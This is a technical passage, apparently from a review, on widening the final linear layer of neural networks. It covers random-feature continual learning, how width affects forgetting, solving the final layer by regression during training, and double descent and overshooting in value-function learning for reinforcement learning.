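The experiments did not meet these conditions. Discarding a quarter of all directions also removed many real ones. The smallest eigenvalue kept was about 10⁶, and some of the discarded eigenvalues must have been nearly as large, so γ was not large.

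The bound on test error is weaker still. It contains the error in estimating the features' second-moment matrix, multiplied by k and divided by the smallest eigenvalue kept. With 10,000 images, k = 7,500 directions and eigenvalues from 10⁶ to 10¹¹, an estimation error of 1% of the largest eigenvalue makes the noise term about 750σ². The theorem shows which quantities matter but can't predict accuracy at these widths.

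### Memory and computation

A p × p matrix in single precision takes 4p² bytes. LoRanPAC stores k directions of length p instead, which takes 4pk bytes.

| Width p | p × p matrix | 10,000 stored directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 25,000 | 2.5 GB | 1 GB |
| 100,000 | 40 GB | 4 GB |

Both methods need additional working memory. The random matrix P adds 0.3 GB at a width of 100,000 and has nearly as many entries as the vision transformer has parameters. McDonnell and colleagues point out that its entries could be random signs, which need only one bit each.

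Solving RanPAC's equations takes on the order of p³ operations, which is 10¹² at a width of 10,000 and 10¹⁵ at 100,000. LoRanPAC needs about p(k + m)² operations for a batch of m images, or 10¹³ when p is 100,000 and k + m is 10,000. Peng and colleagues found that LoRanPAC was up to 1,000 times faster than RanPAC at the same width, partly because RanPAC solves its equations again for each of 17 candidate penalties. At a width of 100,000, LoRanPAC took 27 minutes on a dataset with 24,000 training images.

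Avoiding the storage of old images takes a lot of memory at this width. For the 5,981 training images of ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the stored directions take 1.8 GB. Storing the original 768 features per image would take 18 MB in total, and the random features could be recomputed from them to refit the layer at any time. The benchmark rules don't allow this because they prohibit access to earlier data. Where no such rule applies, storing the original features is simpler.

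### Comparing LoRanPAC with RanPAC

On StanfordCars, a dataset of 196 car models, LoRanPAC scored 74.2% and RanPAC 58.0% when five new classes arrived at a time. But LoRanPAC had ten times as many features, and RanPAC's penalty was chosen on small validation sets. With ten new classes at a time, RanPAC scored 71.4%. By the end, RanPAC's sums contain the same images in both cases, so the same penalty and random matrix would produce the same classifier. A badly chosen penalty therefore explains most of the 13-point drop between ten classes at a time and five.

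Generalised cross-validation may be a more reliable way to choose the penalty. It needs no validation set, because one can compute it from G, the class sums, the number of images and the sum of squared targets.

The table shows average accuracy over the eight datasets, without first-session adaptation. The joint classifiers were trained on all classes at once. The figures for the other methods are also averaged over steps of 5, 10 and 20 classes.

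| Classifier | Width | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, original features | 768 | 76.5% |
| Joint, random features | 100,000 | 76.7% |
| RanPAC | 10,000 | 75.1% |
| LoRanPAC | 10,000 | 74.4% |
| LoRanPAC | 50,000 | 77.2% |
| LoRanPAC | 100,000 | 77.7% |

At equal width, LoRanPAC is slightly less accurate than RanPAC, even though RanPAC's average includes cases where it failed to choose a good penalty. Truncation therefore doesn't regularise better than ridge here, but it makes a width of 100,000 practical and needs little tuning. When Peng and colleagues added a ridge penalty to the truncated fit, the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

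### How much accuracy the extra width adds

The joint classifiers gained very little from the random layer, an average of 0.28 points on four of the datasets and 0.03 on the other four. However, they were trained on cross-entropy with stochastic gradient descent, which converges slowly on features with such a large condition number, so 20 passes may have been too few for them to benefit fully from the random layer.

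On the first four datasets, Peng and colleagues' truncated least-squares fit averaged 74.1% on the original features and 78.6% on the random ReLU features. Without truncation, the fit on the original features averaged 74.5%, and the joint cross-entropy classifier on the same features averaged 76.9%. The random layer thus adds about four points to a least-squares classifier, but less than two points over cross-entropy on the original features. McDonnell and colleagues' results are similar, with a gain of 3.1 points over least squares but only 0.9 over a joint cross-entropy classifier.

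With the random matrix but no ReLU, the truncated fit averaged only 58.3%, although these features contain the same information as the original ones. This is probably because the features span only 768 directions, while LoRanPAC keeps several thousand on each dataset, and the rest contain only rounding error. A cutoff relative to the largest singular value would remove these extra directions, but truncating a fixed percentage may not.

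Widening LoRanPAC from 10,000 to 50,000 features raised the average accuracy by 2.8 points, and doubling the width to 100,000 added only 0.5. Peng and colleagues found no significant further gain at 150,000 or 200,000.

Part of the early gain probably comes from moving away from the interpolation threshold. StanfordCars has 8,144 training images, so a layer with 10,000 features is close to p = n by the end of the stream. When classes arrived ten at a time, widening LoRanPAC from 10,000 to 100,000 features raised its accuracy on StanfordCars from 64.4% to 74.4%. RanPAC, which uses a ridge penalty, reached 71.4% without extra width, so better regularisation alone can provide seven of the ten points. On CIFAR100, which has 50,000 images, the same widening added only 0.7 points.

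Slightly changing the lower layers can improve accuracy more than doubling the width does. For example, first-session adaptation raised LoRanPAC's average accuracy by 1.1 points with RanPAC's training settings and by 2.0 points with another method's.

### Selecting the random features

If many random features are redundant, a narrower layer of carefully selected features might be enough. *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds the layer using the first batch of classes. At each step, the method draws ten candidate blocks of 50 random features and estimates how much each block would reduce the error of a ridge fit to that batch. It adds the best block that passes a threshold. If none passes, it changes the scale of the random weights and tries again. It stops when the error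 is small enough, then freezes the features and updates the final layer by RLS.

For a single candidate feature with values h on the n images of the first batch, the rule accepts the feature only if

2v²/S − v²‖h‖²/S² ≥ 0.01‖e‖²,

where e is the current error on these images, v = h·e, and S is the squared length of the part of h that the existing features can't reproduce, plus a small contribution from the ridge penalty. The left side is positive only if S is more than half of ‖h‖², so the rule rejects features that mostly repeat existing ones. A theorem shows that the error goes to zero if blocks keep passing the test and the adjustment of the older weights does no harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee that another acceptable block exists, though they always found one in their experiments.

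The selected layers had between 14,650 and 15,950 features. With first-session adaptation and five new classes at a time, they scored 72.6% on ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of objects), 55.8% on ImageNet-A, 63.9% on ObjectNet and 79.8% on OmniBenchmark. In the same experiments, LoRanPAC scored 54.8% on ImageNet-A and 76.7% on OmniBenchmark. But Peng and colleagues had reported 80.1% for LoRanPAC on OmniBenchmark with the same type of pretrained network and no adaptation, so whether the guided method leads on OmniBenchmark depends on which LoRanPAC result is used.

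Li and colleagues also compared guided and plain random features at a width of 10,000, without adaptation. The last column of the table shows Peng and colleagues' results for RanPAC at the same width, with ten new classes introduced at a time.

| Dataset | Guided features | Plain random features | RanPAC, run by Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 70.1% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 53.6% | 47.3% | 52.0% |
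| ObjectNet | 59.6% | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| OmniBenchmark | 78.0% | 74.9% | 78.4% |

Guided selection beats the baseline of plain random features by 3 to 7 points but performs about as well as RanPAC, which, like the baseline, uses unselected random features. The experiments used different code and possibly different data splits, so small differences mean little. Still, much of the apparent benefit of selection may come from comparing it with a weak baseline. The baseline is perhaps weak because of its nonlinearity, weight scale or penalty.

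Selection did not improve the condition number either; it was similar to that of plain random features. The numerical advantage comes from the smaller width. At 15,000 features, a p × p matrix takes 0.9 GB. Li and colleagues report that a layer of 100,000 features needed tens of times more peak memory than theirs.

### Random features without a pretrained network

*RanDumb*, by Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, applies random Fourier features directly to image pixels. Its classifier compares each image with the class averages after correcting for correlations between features, so it is closely related to the least-squares classifier. It processes images one at a time without storing them.

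With 25,000 features, RanDumb reached 98.3% on handwritten digits, 55.6% on CIFAR10 and 28.6% on CIFAR100. The best earlier method in this setting scored 92.3%, 58.9% and 26.5%. These comparisons mainly show how hard it is to learn good features when a network sees the classes one after another and makes only a single pass. A network that made one pass over all the classes together reached 74.2% on CIFAR10.

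Going from 1,000 to 25,000 features improved accuracy by 10.4 points on CIFAR10 and 7.0 on CIFAR100, but the last 10,000 features contributed only 1.4 and 1.1 points. The choice of nonlinearity mattered more than those last 10,000 features. Random ReLU features like those in RanPAC reached 48.8% on CIFAR10, almost seven points lower than the Fourier features.

Prabhu and colleagues also tested their classifier directly on the 768 features of a pretrained vision transformer, without a random layer, adding one new class at a time. It scored 1.1 to 4.5 points lower than an improved version of RanPAC on CIFAR100, ImageNet-R and a dataset of bird species, but 9.8 points higher on StanfordCars and 8.4 points higher on ImageNet-A. RanPAC's worst results were on these last two datasets, and Peng and colleagues traced them to its choice of penalty. A poorly chosen penalty can therefore harm a wide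 random layer's results more than the extra features improve them.

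## Widening the final layer while the lower layers train

The methods in the previous section freeze the network before widening the final layer. In ordinary training, the lower layers change at every step, so the features that the final layer receives change too. How much of the regression theory still applies depends on how far the features move, which depends partly on the width.

### Moving features

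The weights (2, −1, 1) exactly fit the two earlier examples, which have features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 3 and 0. If a gradient step on the lower layers changes the first example's features to (1, ½, 1), the same weights predict 2.5 for it instead of 3. The minimum-norm fit to the new features is (2⅔, −⅔, ⅔), but RLS cannot compute it because its matrix P summarises the old features. Any method that stores sums of feature products has this problem. Keeping a buffer of raw inputs avoids it because the network can recompute their features, though this requires another pass through the lower layers.

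Changing features affect the final layer much as a drifting target would. If the lower layers rotate every feature vector, the best weights rotate too, even though the relation between input and target is unchanged. With a signal strength of 1, rotating the best weights by 0.01 radians per example in a random direction moves them by a squared distance of about 0.0001 per example. At that rate of drift, a layer of 100 features did best with a window of about 870 examples. A final layer may therefore need to discount old data even when the data stream is stationary, because the layers below it are still learning.

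Training the lower layers can also damage old predictions directly. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, prove that a two-layer network without nonlinearities can forget a task that a linear model would retain perfectly, although both can represent the same functions. For example, suppose the first task has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the second has input (0, 1) and target 1. A linear model learns the second task without changing its weight for the first. A network with one hidden unit computes v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), and the weights v = 1 and u = (1, 0) solve the first task. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − u₂² constant, so training on the second task ends at v = 1.27 and u₂ = 0.79, which raises the prediction for the first task from 1 to 1.27.

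The amount of forgetting depends on the starting scale. The starting weights v = 3 and u = (⅓, 0) compute the same function as before, but after the second task the first prediction is only 1.006. Since v is already large, a small u₂ fits the new target, and v hardly moves.

Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, work out each layer's contribution for deep networks without nonlinearities. When the network takes a small step on an input x with error e, its output for an old input x′ changes by a sum of terms, one for each layer. The final layer's term is

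η(φ(x)·φ(x′))e,

exactly as in linear regression. Each lower layer adds a term that depends on how much the two inputs overlap at that layer and on the weights above it.

Which layer gets most of the gradient at first depends on whether the input or the output is new. In networks trained from small random weights, 99.9% of the squared gradient was on the lowest layer when a new kind of input had a familiar kind of output, and 99.8% was on the final layer when a familiar input had a new kind of output. These shares describe only the first step, and later steps can involve more layers. They suggest that regression on fixed features is a better guide when familiar inputs get new labels than when the inputs change.

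### Output scaling

Consider a network with one hidden layer of p units and the output

f(x) = (w₁φ₁ + … + w_pφ_p)/(γ√p),

where all weights start with variance 1 and γ is a constant. A gradient step with step size η on an example with error e changes each feature by about ηe/(γ√p), ignoring constant factors. The p small changes all push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about ηe/γ².

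Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, compare two rules for choosing γ and η as the network widens.

| Rule | γ | η | Change in each feature | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent parameterisation | 1 | η₀ | η₀e/√p | η₀e |
| Maximal update parameterisation | γ₀√p | η₀γ₀²p | η₀γ₀e | η₀e |

The output learns equally fast under both rules. Under the neural tangent rule, a network 100 times as wide moves its features only a tenth as far, and in the limit of infinite width the features don't move at all, which is called the lazy regime. Under the maximal update rule, the features move by the same amount at every width, and γ₀ sets that amount. Values near zero give lazy training, while γ₀ = 1 gives the feature-learning regime, which Graldi and colleagues call "rich". They treat the defaults of the software library PyTorch as equivalent to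 the neural tangent rule, so widening a network without changing those defaults also makes its training lazier.

In the lazy regime the regression theory returns in a larger form. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, explain that a network whose weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀ is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀),

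where J(x) holds the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. This is linear regression with J(x) as the features, so the number of features is the number of weights in the whole network. The final layer's own features are among them, as the derivatives with respect to the final weights.

Networks of practical size can be far from this limit. Wenger and colleagues tested a standard condition that requires J to stay nearly constant around the initial weights. A network with one hidden layer and 16 training examples still violated it at a width of 10 million. The image network they tested missed it by many orders of magnitude, and more training data made the violation worse.

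### Width and forgetting in whole networks

Linear theory gives some reason to expect wide networks to forget less, since a new task leaves more directions untouched. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on whole networks. In one experiment, they trained a convolutional network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, split into 20 tasks of five classes, with five passes over each task. As they widened its layers by up to eight times, the accuracy lost on the first task by the end of the last one fell from 42 to 31 percentage points.

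The wider network forgot less even though it learned each task better. Its average accuracy on each task immediately after training rose from 81% to 88%, and its final average accuracy rose from 47% to 60%. Extra depth gave no such benefit. On handwritten digits that rotated further with each task, a network of width 2,048 without replay did at least as well as one of width 32 with a buffer of 125 or 250 old examples. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that gradients from different tasks came closer to right angles as the networks widened, and they suggested lazy training as one explanation.

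Wenger and colleagues repeated the experiments with longer training. On rotated digits, wider versions of a small network again forgot less, and their weights moved relatively less. Wider convolutional networks also forgot less after a few passes over each task, but the benefit disappeared when they were trained to convergence on each task. The convolutional networks' weights still moved a long way at every width tested, so these networks were not in the lazy regime.

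Wenger and colleagues attribute the earlier benefit mainly to incomplete learning, because a network that never reaches high accuracy on a task has less accuracy to lose. That does not fit the figures from Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks reached higher accuracy on each task and still forgot less. The finding that longer training removes the benefit does not depend on this explanation.

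Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, extended the range of widths to 65,536. They trained networks with one hidden layer for five passes on each of five rotations of a dataset. The table gives the average forgetting in percentage points.

| Width | Rotated digits | Rotated clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| 512 | 33.2 | 45.6 |
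| 2,048 | 31.2 | 44.8 |
| 8,192 | 28.9 | 44.5 |
| 32,768 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | 44.6 |

On the digits, each doubling of width reduced forgetting by about 1.1 points, both below and above a width of about 2,000, except for the last doubling, which had no effect. Guha and Lakshman describe forgetting as changing much less beyond a width of about 2,000, but the benefit diminished only per added unit and stayed roughly constant per doubling. Width hardly helped on the clothing images, and on photographs of house numbers it increased forgetting in networks with two or three hidden layers.

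Their theory bounds how much later tasks can change the network's outputs on an earlier one. The bound is proportional to p^(−β), but this assumes that wider networks are lazier, with the relative movement of the weights falling at the same rate. For the digits, the fitted β was 0.31, so halving the bound takes about nine times the width. For the clothing images, β was 0.12, and halving the bound takes more than 300 times the width. Giving each task its own random tenth of the hidden units reduced forgetting far more than widening did. At a width of 16,384, it cut forgetting on the digits from 27.9 points to 0.2, though it requires a task label for each input.

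Graldi and colleagues proposed that these results disagree because the networks differed in how much their features changed during training. They trained six-layer residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, with a base width of 64. Their main benchmark, Split-CIFAR10, presents ten classes of small photographs in successive tasks. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy, so that a network would not look worse just because it had learned more. Wider networks forgot less under the neural tangent rule, but width made almost no difference under the maximal update rule with γ₀ = 1.

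This accounts for the earlier disagreement. The networks of Mirzadeh and colleagues became lazier as they widened, and short training kept them lazy. Graldi and colleagues revisited the experiment of Wenger and colleagues and found that longer training and fairly large step sizes moved the networks further from the lazy regime, so width no longer protected performance on the old tasks. The effect of depth is also consistent with this, since depth increases feature movement under both rules unless one changes the scaling.

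They then varied γ₀ directly, at widths up to 4,096. At low values, the features barely moved and the network forgot little. Above a certain point, feature movement and forgetting both rose sharply. Final accuracy was best at a γ₀ of about 0.1, where the network could learn each new task without overwriting much of what it had already learned. This value was the same at every width, so one can find it on a narrow network and keep it when widening. When the same network trained on all ten classes together, more feature learning always helped.

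The scaling rules show what this means for a network with default settings. Graldi and colleagues set the two rules to coincide at a width of 64, so a neural tangent network of width p corresponds to a maximal update network with

γ₀ = √(64/p).

Under the default rule, γ₀ is 0.125 at a width of 4,096 and 0.1 at 6,400. Widening the layer up to roughly 6,400 would bring γ₀ closer to its best value on this benchmark. Beyond that width, the features would move too little. Changing γ₀ directly has the same effect on feature movement without adding units.

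The best γ₀ depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues varied the similarity on handwritten digits by scrambling a larger or smaller part of each image. With more similar tasks, forgetting began to rise at a higher γ₀, and the best value moved towards 1. (One line in their list of contributions states the opposite, but their experiments clearly show this direction.) On a dataset of photographs in 200 classes, the best γ₀ was low with two classes per task and close to 1 with 40. With many classes per task, the features learned on the first task also suited the later ones and hardly changed afterwards, much as in a pretrained network. In that case, increasing the width reduced forgetting and improved final accuracy.

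Graldi and colleagues' statement that width helps only by reducing feature learning may be too strong. Below the sharp rise in forgetting, wider networks forgot less even at the same γ₀, and the measured feature movement showed no matching change at the rise. Graldi and colleagues also note that their step size grows with γ₀² and may be too large when γ₀ is high, which could explain why the rise is so sharp.

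### Widening only the last hidden layer

All of these comparisons widen the hidden layers throughout the network, or the only hidden layer it has. Widening a single hidden layer also adds trainable weights below the final layer. There is less evidence about widening only the last hidden layer of a deep network, and it is less encouraging.

In *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer image network on ten tasks of ten classes, with a buffer of 2,000 images from earlier tasks. The network normally averages each final feature map into one number. They kept four regional averages per map instead, which quadrupled the number of features and added about 150,000 weights to a network of 11 million. Average forgetting fell from 35.8 to 34.2 points, a change no larger than the variation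 between runs. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 86.4% to 84.6%, a clearer difference. The extra features were finer averages of the same maps, so this experiment does not show what newly learned features would do.

For a fixed dataset, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, examined what the extra units in a wide last hidden layer learn. They took trained image classifiers, kept a random subset of the units in that layer and deleted the rest without retraining. Above a certain size, a subset had three properties:

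- It still classified almost all the training images correctly.
- A linear map could reconstruct the whole layer from it almost perfectly.
- The errors in that reconstruction were nearly uncorrelated between units.

Doimo and colleagues call such subsets "clones", because each carries the same information plus its own noise. On CIFAR-10 a clone needed about 100 of the layer's 512 units, and on CIFAR-100 about 200 of 1,024, so each layer held about five copies. Averaging over the copies reduces the noise, and the gap between the network's test error and that of a large ensemble of networks shrank in proportion to 1/√p, so doubling the width removes about 29% of the remaining gap. This closely resembles the hidden-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, which assumes that each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same few properties. Here, training produced features of this kind.

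The copies appeared only when training included weight decay, a ridge penalty on the weights, and continued until the training error reached zero. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network with 8,192 final features still misclassified about 8% of its training images and formed no copies. The lower layers also had to be wide enough. When Doimo and colleagues widened only the last hidden layer of a narrow network on CIFAR-10, its test error did not fall. Widening the intermediate layers while keeping the last one the same size did produce copies. Extra width in the last layer seems to help only when the layers below can already compute everything the task needs.

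In the CIFAR networks, the final layer had only 512 features for 50,000 training examples, too few to fit every label if the features had been generic. It could fit all the labels because the lower layers had arranged the features to make the classes separable, so we can infer little about such a layer from the peak at p = n.

Ariosto, Pacelli and colleagues (2022), in *Universal mean field upper bound for the generalisation gap*, study this case, with p much smaller than n. Let ε be the squared error of the best possible final layer on the given features. Least squares then has a training error of about ε(1 − p/n) and a test error of about ε(1 + p/n), so the gap between them is 2εp/n. Since ε is never larger than the null predictor's error, the gap is at most a fraction

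2p/n

of that error, whatever the lower layers compute. For 512 features and 50,000 examples this is about 2%. In his thesis, Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, stresses that the bound depends on the size of the last layer and not on the total number of weights.

With frozen random lower layers and 400 final features, the gap in the simulations did shrink in proportion to 1/n. Widening the final layer increased the gap almost linearly when the target was quadratic. When the target was linear, widening hardly changed the gap, because the extra features also reduced ε.

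The argument is much weaker for trained features than for frozen ones. The calculation averages over datasets while holding the features fixed, but trained features depend on the dataset. A large enough network can fit random labels. Its training error is then zero and its test error is at least that of the null predictor, so the gap between them is at least 100%, where the bound allows 2%. Ariosto and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not a rigorous theorem. It may describe networks that learn a real pattern, but it cannot guarantee that a narrow final layer prevents overfitting. It also concerns only the gap, and a wider layer can have a larger gap but a lower test error.

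### Solving the final layer during training

One way to keep the final layer matched to changing features is to recompute it by regression at every step, as Galashov and colleagues do. They show that the final weights can be treated as constants when computing the gradient for the lower layers, even though those weights depend on the lower layers. This works because, at the regression solution, a small change in the final weights has no first-order effect on the loss, and it avoids differentiating through a matrix inverse.

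They also compare the improvement from solving the final layer exactly with that from a single gradient step. The difference grows when the squared singular values of the features are spread out. Suppose 90% of the squared error that a better final layer could remove lies along directions with a squared singular value of 1, and 10% along directions with a value of 100. Their bound then limits even the best gradient step to 12% of the exact solution's improvement.

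When the final layer is solved exactly on each batch, the regression uses only that batch's data, so n is the batch size. A final layer with 4,096 features can fit a batch of 32 exactly, including the noise, and its weights then change drastically from one batch to the next. To limit these changes, Galashov and colleagues add λ‖w − w_t‖² to the squared error, where w_t are the previous weights. Levinstein and colleagues use the same kind of penalty between tasks.

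For a batch of one example, the solution is

w ← w + eφ/(λ + ‖φ‖²),

which is NLMS with γ = 1 and a constant added to the squared length. For larger batches, λ determines how long the layer remembers. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and λ = 1,000, a batch of 32 moves the weights about 3% of the way to its own solution, so the layer in effect averages over roughly the last 1,000 examples. A batch of 2,048 moves them 67% of the way. Galashov and colleagues found that values of λ around 1,000 worked well across their settings and that smaller batches needed larger ones.

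The method stores only the weights from earlier batches, with no sums of old features. An earlier alternative keeps a running average of past solutions. According to Galashov and colleagues, this averaging makes training unstable because the final layer and the lower layers no longer minimise the same loss.

They tested the method on fixed datasets with many passes, so the results show how it handles features that change during training, not data that changes over time. The first task was to predict 12 chemical properties of about 133,000 small molecules. Solving each batch separately failed at small batch sizes and became competitive only at a batch size of 2,048. With the penalty on changes, the method consistently had lower squared error than ordinary training when SGD updated the lower layers. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the two performed about equally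 well.

On a second task, predicting how a fluid's velocity evolves, Galashov and colleagues compared the method with solving each batch separately. Solving separately failed at the smallest batch size, and with SGD it did consistently worse at batch sizes of 8 and 32. With Adam, the two approaches performed about equally well at batch sizes from 8 to 128. Galashov and colleagues conjecture that Adam's per-parameter step sizes partly make up for a poor final layer. If so, a better optimiser may provide much of the benefit on the molecule task too.

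A third test, on estimating causal effects, checked whether the final layer had gone stale by refitting it to the whole training set after training. The refitted weights gave nearly the same error as the weights the method had reached on its own. In classification, the method performed as well as cross-entropy training when the number of classes was small or moderate, but worse when it was large.

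As Galashov and colleagues describe it, each solution takes time proportional to p³ plus the batch size times p². Training was 10–15% slower with large batches, and 2.4 times slower with batches of 32 and 4,096 features. When the batch is smaller than the width, an equivalent formula is much cheaper:

w ← w + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹(y − Φw).

The matrix to invert now has one row per example in the batch. For a batch of 32, the main computation takes about 4 million multiplications at a width of 4,096 and 100 million at 100,000, so the time grows only in proportion to the width.

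## Widening the final layer of a value function in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, chooses actions and receives rewards. A value function predicts the total future reward from a given state, with rewards discounted by a factor γ, such as 0.95, for each step of delay. Many agents compute it with a neural network whose final layer is linear, so the value of state s is V(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the input to that layer and w is its weights. Training the network resembles regression, except that the data contain rewards, not values, so the agent builds its targets partly from its own predictions.

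### Targets that contain the layer's own prediction

Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The target for V(s) is then r + γV(s′). Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts the weights in proportion to the TD error δ:

δ = r + γw·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)

w ← w + ηδφ(s).

With γ = 0, this is the SGD rule for predicting the immediate reward. With a larger γ, each step also changes the target. Let state A have features (1, 0, 1) and state B have features (0, 1, 1), as in the earlier examples. The agent alternates between them and earns a reward of 3 when it leaves A and 0 when it leaves B. With γ = 0.5, the true values are 4 for A and 2 for B. Starting from zero weights, a step that fits the first target of 3 exactly gives the weights (1.5, 0, 1.5). These weights also raise the prediction for B to 1.5, so the target for A rises to 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75.

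Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) instead solves directly for weights that agree with their own targets. Let the rows of Φ be the features of the n states that the agent left, the rows of Φ′ those of the states it reached, and r the vector of rewards. With a ridge penalty λ, the solution is

ŵ = [Φᵀ(Φ − γΦ′) + λI]⁻¹Φᵀr.

In the example, a tiny λ gives weights close to (2, 0, 2), which predict 4 and 2. *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same idea to deep networks. Its method periodically passes collected data through the current lower layers and refits the last layer by least squares.

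The examples are not independent either, because successive states tend to be similar. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Squeezing More from the Stream* that a network learning from such a stream can overfit its most recent experience. Replaying stored transitions reduces the correlation, but *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that replay introduces its own distribution shift.

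### An error peak at the number of distinct states

*On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) analysed LSTD with a ridge penalty and random features. The agent's behaviour was fixed, so the only task was to predict values. The paper found double descent, with the peak where the width p equals the number of distinct states visited, m, rather than the number of transitions, n.

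Every visit to a given state produces the same feature vector, so after a thousand trips between A and B, Φ still has only two different rows. Further visits improve the estimates of the average reward and of where the agent goes next, but do not add new directions to the row space of Φ.

Brellmann and colleagues ran one test on Taxi-v3, a small simulated taxi game with 356 states under the agent's policy. They used a single path of 5,000 transitions, which visited 310 of those states, and kept it fixed while drawing the random features 30 times. The penalty was 10⁻⁹ in the paper's scaling, or about 0.0016 in the formula above. They measured the Bellman error, the mean squared difference between each state's predicted value and its expected target. The true error covers all states, weighted by how often the agent visits them in the long run, while the training error covers only the recorded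 transitions.

The true error peaked at about 310 features and fell again beyond that. A layer of this width would seem safely narrow, because there were 16 transitions per feature. The peak could not be detected from the training error, which was already near its minimum at 310 features and hardly changed as more were added.

As in regression, an exact fit at the threshold requires large weights. Their effects cancel at the 310 visited states but not at the 46 unvisited states. Wrong values at unvisited states also distort the true targets of visited states that can lead to them.

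In the paper's large-sample theory, finite width multiplies the ridge penalty by 1 + ρ and also adds a correction directly to the error. Brellmann and colleagues attribute the peak to these two corrections, which both vanish as the penalty or the ratio p/m grows. On Taxi-v3, ρ fell from about 10⁷ below the threshold to about 10 above it.

A larger penalty removed the peak in the experiments too, as did visiting every state. In an artificial problem with 500 states, the peak shrank as the number visited rose from about 430 to 499, and it disappeared at 500. Changing γ from 0 to 0.99 in a grid world made little difference to the peak. Since γ = 0 is ordinary regression on the rewards, the moving target does not seem to cause the peak.

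These experiments are weaker evidence of how well a wide layer generalises, because each state's description was a Gaussian vector of 50 numbers, which probably contains little information about how states relate to one another. The second descent may therefore show only that predictions for unvisited states become less extreme, not that they become accurate. The theory also doesn't cover agents that improve their behaviour as they learn.

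### An agent that keeps finding new states

As an agent explores, the number of distinct states it has seen, m, grows. If it refits a 1,000-feature layer by LSTD on all its data with a tiny ridge penalty, the peak comes when it has seen about 1,000 distinct states, whether that takes 2,000 steps or two million. If it then stops exploring, it stays at the peak however many more transitions it collects. An agent confined to 310 states would not reach the peak with the same layer, however long it ran, but could do so after gaining access to a new area. The ridge penalty should therefore be large enough to suppress the peak from the start.

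Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so m is close to n. But many are nearly identical, so the threshold again depends on the number of strong directions.

The peak is also hard to detect from TD errors. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the TD loss can rise while learning is going well, because the agent is reaching unfamiliar states. They instead used policy entropy, a measure of how randomly the agent chooses actions. In the game Frozen Lake, the entropy of their largest networks stayed high for longer before it fell, and they interpreted this as double descent. This is weak evidence for a peak at p = m, because entropy is not a prediction error and even the narrowest network had at least as many hidden units (64) as the game's standard maps have squares (16 or 64).

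### Overshooting in streaming reinforcement learning

A streaming agent learns from each transition once and does not store it. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) ran three standard deep methods this way on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. Median performance was close to a random policy's, even with the best of 30 settings for each task, and recovered only when the methods had large enough buffers of stored transitions.

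One cause is overshooting, where an update moves the prediction past its target. A small TD step with step size η and TD error δ changes the current prediction by about ηδ‖∇V‖², where ∇V is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. For the final layer alone, ∇V is the feature vector φ. Widening the layer increases ‖φ‖² and so lowers the largest safe step size, as in supervised streams. The gradient also varies from state to state, so a fixed η sometimes moves the prediction much too far. A batch would average out many of these errors.

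The moving target can hide an overshoot. After a step on the final layer, the TD error on the same transition is

[1 − η(‖φ‖² − γφ·φ′)]δ,

where φ and φ′ are the features of the two states. Suppose they are equal and γ = 0.99. A step 50 times too large then moves the prediction by 50 times the TD error. The target moves by 49.5 times the TD error, so the new TD error is half the old one and the step looks successful. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, raise this problem with methods that detect an overshoot by a change in the sign of the TD error.

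Recent methods limit the step in several ways. Overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), from the first version of Elsayed and colleagues' work, replaces η with

η / max(1, ηκ·max(1, |δ|)·‖z‖₁),

where κ is a constant, z is a decaying sum of recent gradients and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries. That sum covers the whole network, so each weight tends to move less as the network grows. The revised version instead divides each weight's proposed update by a slowly decaying maximum of its recent sizes, which keeps every weight's movement below η. Sharifnassab and colleagues extend NLMS to the whole network with the rule

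w ← w + cδ∇V/‖∇V‖²,

which moves the prediction by about a fraction c of the TD error. On three simulated robots, with z reduced to the current gradient, 98% of the actual changes in value were between about 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended ones.

The table applies these rules to a linear layer with p features of size 1, a TD error of at least 1 and no memory of earlier gradients.

| Rule | Change in each weight | Change in prediction |
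|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size | η\|δ\| | ηp\|δ\| |
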